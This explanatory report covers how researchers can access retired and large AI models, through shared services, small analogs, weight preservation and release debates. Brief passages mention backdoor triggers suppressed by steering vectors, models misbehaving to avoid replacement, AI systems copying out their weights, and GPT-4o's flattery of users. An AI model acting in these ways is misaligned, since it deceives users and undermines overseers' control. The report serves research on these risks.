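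In tests with Llama 3.1 70B, loading the model on a research machine took 43.6 seconds, while setting it up through NDIF, where it was already in memory, took 0.7 seconds. Patching a batch of 32 examples then took 1.99 seconds on the research machine and 2.37 seconds through NDIF, so the machine's faster patching would make up for its slower loading after about 114 batches. The main saving from NDIF is that researchers don't need their own machine. Running eight H100s all year at Lambda's price costs about $280,000, which is more than most groups can afford, but a hundred groups sharing them would pay $2,800 each.

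The tested version handled requests one at a time, so users sharing a model had to wait. With up to 100 simulated users sending requests to a small model, the typical wait grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. Such a system suits short experiments much better than long ones.

In June 2026 NDIF was free to use and counted more than 110 published papers that had used the service or its software. It had one machine with eight H200 GPUs, with 141 GB of memory each, and six smaller machines. It listed Llama 3.1 70B as "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-weight DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which presumably means that the server has to load them first. In 2025 it invited researchers to join a pilot for loading other models on request (NDIF 2025). Grok-1 would fit on the large machine at 16 bits per weight, but someone would have to supply a version for PyTorch, the framework that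 NNsight uses.

The US government funds the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) through the NSF, its main funder of basic science. The NSF announced a $9 million grant and had committed $6.2 million of it by August 2025, according to HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. The award runs until the end of April 2028. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, only users with an American affiliation or collaborator can use the publicly funded machines. So NDIF might close or turn people away, as OpenAI did with Codex, but unlike with Codex, anyone else could then load the same weights and carry on.

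A shared service is useful for interpretability only if it gives researchers access to a model's internals. Argonne National Laboratory launched a shared service in 2026 that runs open-weight models for scientists, but Nextgov/FCW's *Argonne launches high-performance computing-backed AI research service* (2026) describes it as a way to analyse data faster, which an ordinary API can also offer.

Companies could run a service like NDIF for their closed models too. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues considered this technically feasible without releasing the weights, and encouraged commercial providers to try it. They meant proprietary models in general, but a retired model would be an obvious candidate because its internals are worth less to competitors. Researchers could then do much of what they would do with the weights, but only for as long as the company chose to pay for the hardware. If it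 shut the service down, they could no longer reproduce earlier results, just as when a company withdraws a model snapshot from its API.

### Small models as stand-ins

Another way to cut the cost is to release a smaller model. Upadhyay, Bandi and two colleagues at Martian, an AI company, proposed in *Position* (2025) that governments require companies to release a small "analog" of every frontier model within one to three months of releasing the original. The analog would have 0.5 to 5 per cent as many weights as the original. The company would train it on the same data, then distil the original into it by training it to imitate the original's outputs. The analog would appear long before the original was superseded.

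Their case rests on evidence that findings carry over from small models to large ones. Most of it concerns steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to make some behaviour more or less likely. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger that made several models misbehave almost every time it appeared. They found a vector that suppressed this in a model with half a billion weights, translated it for models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and cut their misbehaviour to below 5 per cent. In another experiment, vectors from Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights worked about as well in a Llama model with 8 billion weights as that model's own vectors did.

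These results cover translation between models that differ in size by at most a factor of eight. An analog at 5 per cent of the original's size would require translation across a factor of 20, and one at 0.5 per cent across a factor of 200. The translation also requires data from both models, so an outsider with only the analog could find a promising vector, but only the company could translate it and check that it worked.

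The cost estimate also looks too low. Upadhyay and colleagues put the cost of an analog with 8 billion weights at $92,759, most of it for 5,700 GPU-hours of training from scratch. Meta reported using 1.46 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 8B, about 250 times as many. An analog that learned from all the original's data would probably cost millions of dollars, which a large developer could still easily afford.

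An analog cannot reveal how the original works. Distillation trains the small model to give the same answers, but models can reach the same answers by different calculations, as the toy model and its rival did. The analog would also lack abilities that appear only at scale, and it might lack rare failures that never came up during distillation. Lo and colleagues' rule about norms failed only in Grok-1, which suggests that findings from an analog may not hold for the original. Analogs would be good for developing methods and teaching students on hardware that most universities have, so they complement the release of an old model but can't replace it.

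### Goodfire's study of DeepSeek R1

Work on the largest open models is rare but possible. DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion weights that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Later that year, the interpretability company Goodfire trained two sparse autoencoders on it, the first published for a model of that size, and reported the results in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*.

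A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that approximates a model's activations for each token as a sum of terms *f*ₙ·*d*ₙ. Each *d*ₙ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and *f*ₙ is its strength. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so each sum uses only a few features from a long list. Ideally, each feature then matches something a person can recognise. Goodfire trained one autoencoder on general reasoning and the other on mathematics, and found features for behaviours such as backtracking, when R1 abandons a line of reasoning and tries another.

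The researchers then turned features up to see whether R1's behaviour changed. By turning up a "division" feature, they could make R1 divide when it was asked for 1,024 times 2. This failed if they started at the first token of the response, so they had to wait until R1 had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about". More than 95 per cent of R1's English reasoning begins with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that R1 treats such openings as part of the question.

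The second finding concerned turning a feature up too far, which usually makes a model fixate on it and then produce nonsense. With some features, R1 first went back to its normal behaviour and produced nonsense only at still higher strengths. Goodfire proposed that R1's training in reasoning leads it to detect its own confusion and correct course. That is a guess from a few examples, and the researchers said they had not studied either effect systematically. DeepSeek also published the weights of V3, the model of the same size from which it made R1, and V3 is a good control. If V3 shows the same reversal, the training in reasoning is not the cause.

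Goodfire did not disclose its computing costs and said only that it had used its own software to run the model. At 8 bits, R1's weights come to 671 GB, just too much for one machine with eight H100s, so a similar project would need two, at $64 an hour, or one with larger chips. Goodfire also shared the expense by publishing databases of the passages that activate each feature most strongly, which are on its download page, *DeepSeek R1 SAE l37*. Researchers who cannot run R1 can use these to judge, without any GPU, whether a feature means what Goodfire thinks it does, but they would still need the model to test whether the feature affects R1's behaviour.

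### Kimi K3 and the growth of open models

Grok-1's size no longer stands out. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly nine times as many as Grok-1. Moonshot called it the first open model of its class and conceded that it still trailed the best proprietary models (Kimi, 2026). The download is 1.56 TB (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). It would be several times larger if Moonshot had not trained the model to work with 4-bit weights.

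| Model | Released | Weights | Memory for weights | Machines with eight H100s | Hourly rent at Lambda's price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | March 2024 | 314 billion | 628 GB at 16 bits | 1 | $32 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion | 810 GB at 16 bits | 2 | $64 |
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 671 billion | 671 GB at 8 bits | 2 | $64 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB, mostly at 4 bits | 3 | $96 |

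K3 needs at least three machines. Moonshot recommends 64 or more closely linked chips. Before its October 2026 price revision, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed a 72-chip system at $762 an hour, or about $30,000 for a 40-hour project. But Moonshot's advice is for serving many customers efficiently, so a researcher who can accept slow answers doesn't need to follow it. K3 is too large for NDIF's biggest machine, which holds 1,128 GB.

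K3 also uses only 16 of its 896 experts at a time, less than 2 per cent, while Grok-1 uses a quarter of its experts. A researcher running K3 alone would pay for a lot of memory that sits idle at any given moment. This makes sharing more attractive, if the service can process many users' requests together.

A retired closed model of Grok-1's size now looks cheap to run beside K3, the largest open model, so its cost is a weaker reason to withhold it than it was in 2024. But researchers who want a large and capable model to study already have K3, and most of them can't afford to do much with it. To justify the cost of running a retired model, they would need questions about that particular model, such as why it behaved as it did or whether a published result about it was right.

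## Retired models as a historical record, 2025 and 2026

Some questions about a model will occur to people only after its developer has withdrawn it. *AI Model History is Being Lost*, an essay on the personal website vale.rocks, gives this as a historical reason to keep old models usable. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022 with a model fine-tuned from GPT-3.5. That model shaped the public's idea of AI, but outsiders can no longer run it, so they cannot try a new test on it or compare it with a current model. The essay cites only one notable earlier discussion, a 2024 article by Johnson and Obradovich on how companies should retire AI systems.

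### What later researchers would want from old models

vale.rocks expects researchers to discover traits in future models and then want to know whether the older ones had them too. Papers and saved conversations are poor substitutes for the model here. A log contains answers to whatever people happened to ask, and a paper covers only what its authors thought worth measuring.

A second reason to release old weights is to measure trends. Someone who devises a test of political bias in 2028 can run it only on the models that still exist. *Performance Evaluation of 18 Generative AI Models* compared models from four services on Japan's 2024 pharmacist licensing examination, and it already had to mark GPT-3.5, o1-preview and Gemini 1.0 Pro as deprecated. A later team could add results from another year's exam only for the models still available. Statisticians can estimate a rough trend in overall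 ability by linking an old test to a new one through models that took both, but this doesn't work for a trait that nobody measured at the time.

Old models are also evidence about the period in which people used them. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, calculates that GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, longer than any other except the original. A historian of 2024 and 2025 might want to know how it tended to respond when people asked about their marriages or their symptoms. In *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, a letter on OpenAI's forum, Lify called the effect of such systems a matter of historical record and asked the company to publish a policy on what happens to weights after retirement. *AI Debris* (2026) adds that a withdrawn system can continue to influence decisions and make accountability less clear. Someone investigating one of those decisions might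 need to query the system that contributed to it.

The weights would not recreate ChatGPT, though. Wu notes that from September 2025 the service could switch to another model during a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had chosen. A saved chat labelled GPT-4o may therefore contain answers from another model, so a historian would need OpenAI's records of the switching as well as the weights.

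### A test that needs the GPT-4o of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, found its answers overly flattering, and rolled the update back. Suppose a psychologist in 2030 wants to know whether the updated model flattered everybody's ideas or mainly the user's. The psychologist submits 500 business plans to the versions from before and after the update, presenting each plan once as the user's work and once as a stranger's, and asks for a mark out of ten. Say the updated version gives the user's plans 8.5 on average and the stranger's 6, while the earlier version gives 7 and 6.2. The gap grew from 0.8 points to 2.5, so the update added 1.7 points of favouritism. The psychologist could not get these figures from old conversations, because hardly anyone submitted the same plan under both descriptions.

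The psychologist could do that much through an API, but needs the weights to look for the cause. The psychologist averages the activations over the 500 prompts about the user's plans and subtracts the average for the prompts about the stranger's plans, which gives a direction that separates the two cases. The psychologist then removes that direction from the activations while the April version marks the user's plans. If the marks fall from 8.5 towards 6, the flattery depended on how the model represented authorship. If the marks don't change, the cause is probably elsewhere, or the direction didn't capture it.

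Researchers could instead train an open model to flatter users and study it, but this would teach them only how flattery can arise, not how it arose in the product that millions of people were using.

OpenAI may still have the April version, but never sold it as a dated snapshot. In March 2025 the company said it planned to bring the improvements in its current chat version to a dated model. According to Wu, it had not done so by the time of the study, and the newest dated snapshot was still the one from 20 November 2024. OpenAI removed the undated version, chatgpt-4o-latest, from the API on 17 February 2026. A promise to release "GPT-4o" would therefore have to specify which version. xAI's release of Grok 2.5 has already raised the same problem.

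### Altman on GPT-4 as a museum artefact

When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025, Sam Altman wrote in a farewell post to the model, quoted by LatestLY, "we will proudly keep your weights on a special hard drive". He said the drive would go to some historians in the future.

When OpenAI (2025) took questions from the public in October 2025, someone asked whether it would ever open-source old models such as the original GPT-4. Altman replied that it might release them as "museum artifacts someday", but that GPT-4 was not a particularly useful open model: "It's big. It's not that good." He said OpenAI could probably build a very small model that was more powerful, and that people would get more use out of it.

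Altman's answer is a good one for someone who wants a free tool, but it does not help a historian, who wants GPT-4 because of what it was in 2023 and would have no use for a stronger substitute. He did not mention misuse or trade secrets, but he was improvising, so the omission is weak evidence that OpenAI has no such concerns.

It is also hard to plan research around "someday." In the same session, Altman said that OpenAI had no plans to retire GPT-4o, but he declined to promise that it would keep the model forever. About three months later, on 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February.

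OpenAI then shut down the oldest GPT-4 snapshot in its API on 26 March 2026. It scheduled shutdowns on 23 October for the June 2023 GPT-4 snapshot, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, the first GPT-4o snapshot and several reasoning models, including o1 and o4-mini. By 18 November these models were no longer on its list of upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with their having been shut down on schedule. The two remaining GPT-4o snapshots are due to be shut down on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced this on 14 October, three months ahead, which is half the minimum notice it promises for generally available models. It allows shorter notice when safety or compliance requires it, but it lists no such reason here.

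### Would a newer open model do instead?

By the time a company retires a frontier model, outsiders can usually download a better one, because open models trail the best closed ones by months and developers keep their models in service for a year or more. Kimi K3, for example, is far more capable than GPT-4. On this view, releasing GPT-4 would give researchers a weaker model when they already have more large models than they can study.

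For questions about large models in general, the objection seems right. Someone who wants to know how models do arithmetic, or whether experts specialise, should use the best-documented open model that fits the budget. A retired closed model would be released without its training data and often without its base model, so it might well be the worse choice even if free to run.

Answering some general questions does require an old model, but seldom a closed one. *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning* tested GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on predicting clinical outcomes for patients with sepsis, leukaemia and gastric cancer. The test required that neither model had seen the answers. GPT-4o's training knowledge ended in October 2023 and Llama's in December 2023, and the three datasets appeared between January 2024 and March 2025. The GPT-4o snapshot dates from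 August 2024, so later tuning could in principle have included the two earlier datasets, but not the gastric cancer one. A newer model might have memorised all three. Old models become more useful for such tests as more data is published after their training. But Llama serves this purpose as well as GPT-4o does, and anyone with two suitable GPUs can repeat the Llama half of the study indefinitely, while the GPT-4o half will become impossible to repeat on the standard API in January 2027.

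Questions about a specific model can be answered only with that model. Researchers need GPT-4o to study why it flattered people, and they need GPT-4 to check a published claim about it, as researchers discovered with Codex. Other models can be enough for studying some trends. Successive Llama models show how Meta's open models changed, which may be all that a study of training methods needs. But a study of how the advice given to the public changed has to include the closed models, because most people used those.

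The historical case for release is therefore narrower than vale.rocks suggests. It is strong for a few models that were very widely used or behaved unusually, and weak for minor updates that nobody remembers. Because nobody can be sure in advance which minor updates will matter, there is good reason to store all of them, which costs little, but not necessarily to publish them all.

### Anthropic's promise to keep its weights

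Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of every model it had released publicly, and of every model it uses heavily inside the company from then on, for at least as long as Anthropic exists. The company will also write a report on each model when it retires it, and will interview the model about its development and use. It listed the loss of research on past models as one downside of retirement, along with harm to users attached to a model, possible harm to the models' welfare, and the risk that a model facing replacement will misbehave to avoid it.

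Researchers could still study retired models in future, because Anthropic can bring back a model whose weights it has kept. But Anthropic did not promise to let outsiders use the stored models, examine their internals or download them. Nor did it promise to publish the retirement reports it will preserve. The commitment does not cover training data or intermediate checkpoints, and it ends if the company ceases to exist. In *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who covers AI, described the promise as formalising what he assumed and hoped Anthropic was already doing.

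Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users of its chat service, and to others by request through the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives researchers' interest in the model as one reason for this and says the company plans to grant requests liberally. Researchers can rerun old prompts on Opus 3 but cannot inspect its internals. Anthropic has not committed to doing the same for other models, because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models it serves.

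In *On model weight preservation*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, calls the loss to researchers a "fairly uncontroversial" argument for keeping old models. But he thinks Anthropic should not have promised unconditionally to keep its models' weights. Developers have often found new abilities in a model months after releasing it. If one of these turns out to be an extreme talent for designing biological weapons, he argues, Anthropic should be free to destroy the weights, because a thief might steal them or an AI system might copy them out.

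This is a serious objection to keeping every model, and an even stronger one to publishing them. A reader of Häggström's post replied that the company could keep such a model offline for a limited time so that safety researchers could find out how the danger arose. That seems better than immediate deletion if the site is secure, because the dangerous model is the one that most needs explaining. Deletion would also achieve little if the company kept running a successor with the same ability, so it makes sense mainly as part of a decision to give up that ability altogether.

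### Keeping a stored model usable

*A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* (2025) warns of bit rot, the gradual corruption of stored data as disks and tapes age. In a language model, most single errors would make no noticeable difference, but a few could be disastrous. In the 16-bit format that many developers use, a weight of 0.01 becomes about 3 × 10³⁶ if one particular bit flips, and a number that large would swamp everything the model computes afterwards. Archivists can guard against this by keeping several copies and a checksum, a short code computed from the file, and replacing any copy whose checksum no longer matches. The copies are cheap to store, since even Kimi K3 fits on an ordinary hard drive.

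The software that runs a model is harder to maintain than the weights file. It relies on libraries and drivers whose makers stop supporting old hardware after some years, so engineers will eventually have to rewrite it for new chips. Those chips may round numbers differently. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that changes the rest of the answer.

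Archivists use the term "significant properties" for the features a copy must retain to count as the same object, and *A Use Case Lens on Digital Cultural Heritage* calls for an urgent effort to define them for AI. For a language model, a sensible choice would be the probabilities it assigns to each next word, within a small tolerance. A developer could save these for a few thousand prompts on the day it retires a model, and engineers who rewrite the software to run that model in 2040 could compare their results with the saved ones. Without that record, they might get the model running but be unable to tell whether it still behaves as it did. Anthropic's commitment covers the weights and a report but does not mention reference outputs or the software that runs the model.

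Publishing a retired model's weights spreads the work of preserving it among more people. Many users then hold copies, and anyone can adapt the code to new machines, though nobody has to.

### Storage, access or release

According to vale.rocks, Johnson and Obradovich proposed that developers deploy outdated models on request, with users paying for the computing and monitoring, and that the law not penalise developers for offering them. They also suggested that a public body or another third party could host the models, and noted that open release would be best for preservation. vale.rocks agrees about open release but thinks the other ideas are unrealistic, because companies gain nothing from exposing embarrassing old models and could refuse a journalist investigating them. Access on request has proved realistic for at least one popular model, Opus 3, but Anthropic decides who gets access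 and could still refuse such a journalist.

| | Storage only | API access on request | Access to internals on a host's machines | Public release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude models under the 2025 commitment | Claude Opus 3 | Open models on NDIF; no retired closed model | Grok-1 |
| Repeat old prompts | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Study activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who can end access | No access to end | Developer | Host or developer | Nobody, once people have copies |
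| Main cost to the developer | Storage | Running the model | Running it, or securing it with a host | Preparing the files |
| Misuse | Only after theft | Developer can monitor and block | Host can monitor and block | Nobody can block it |

The third option would allow even the test of flattery without making the weights public. A developer could also deposit a sealed copy with a national library in case the host ran out of money, to be opened after a fixed number of years or if the company fails. Altman's hard drive for historians would be close to this if OpenAI named a recipient and a date for opening it.

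### The campaign to save GPT-4o

Users were the most vocal in demanding a retired model's weights. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o after protests. That month a user, Jacqui Damore, started *Open Source GPT-4o*, a petition for openly licensed weights that cites xAI's releases as precedents. Most of the petition is accounts from people who say the model helped them through grief, panic or depression.

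A second petition, *Save GPT-4o*, dates from 1 February 2026, three days after OpenAI announced the model's final retirement. It drew more on the research argument, asking for the weights and architecture under a non-commercial research licence so that people could "preserve, study, and build upon" the model. It also cited Anthropic's commitment as a precedent, although Anthropic had not offered to release anything. The page shows 463 signatures, compared with 1,966 for Damore's.

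Not everyone in the movement wanted the weights released. In May 2026 the #Keep4o Community (2026) asked OpenAI to restore access for paying users or sell a special tier for old models. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reported that on 7 October a supporter called BlueBeba proposed an "archival" release. OpenAI would publish the finished weights of GPT-4o as part of a general policy for retired models, but keep the training data, internal tools and tuning methods private. BlueBeba compared this to handing over a cooked dish without the recipe, and accused OpenAI of calling the model too outdated to keep running but too valuable to release.

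Those two positions are compatible, because a model can be too weak to sell and still reveal something to competitors about how its developer builds models, a possibility that vale.rocks also raises. OpenAI also had a safety reason. In the October 2025 session, Altman said that GPT-4o could make things worse for people in a fragile psychiatric state and that OpenAI was therefore moving some conversations to other models. Anyone running downloaded weights could leave out such protections, and a research licence would be almost impossible to enforce against a person using the model alone at home.

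GPT-4o's record of harm makes it unusually valuable to study but risky to release. Controlled access would let researchers study it while limiting the risk, but most of the campaigners would still not get back the companion they want. The number of campaigners is therefore poor evidence of scientific demand. Wu collected 61,846 posts from the movement and found that people wanted to keep GPT-4o because they valued long-term conversation with it and had doubts about its replacements and OpenAI's decisions. Wu classified the posts with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI will also withdraw from the API on 14 January 2027, so anyone who wants to repeat the classification with the same model has about six weeks left.
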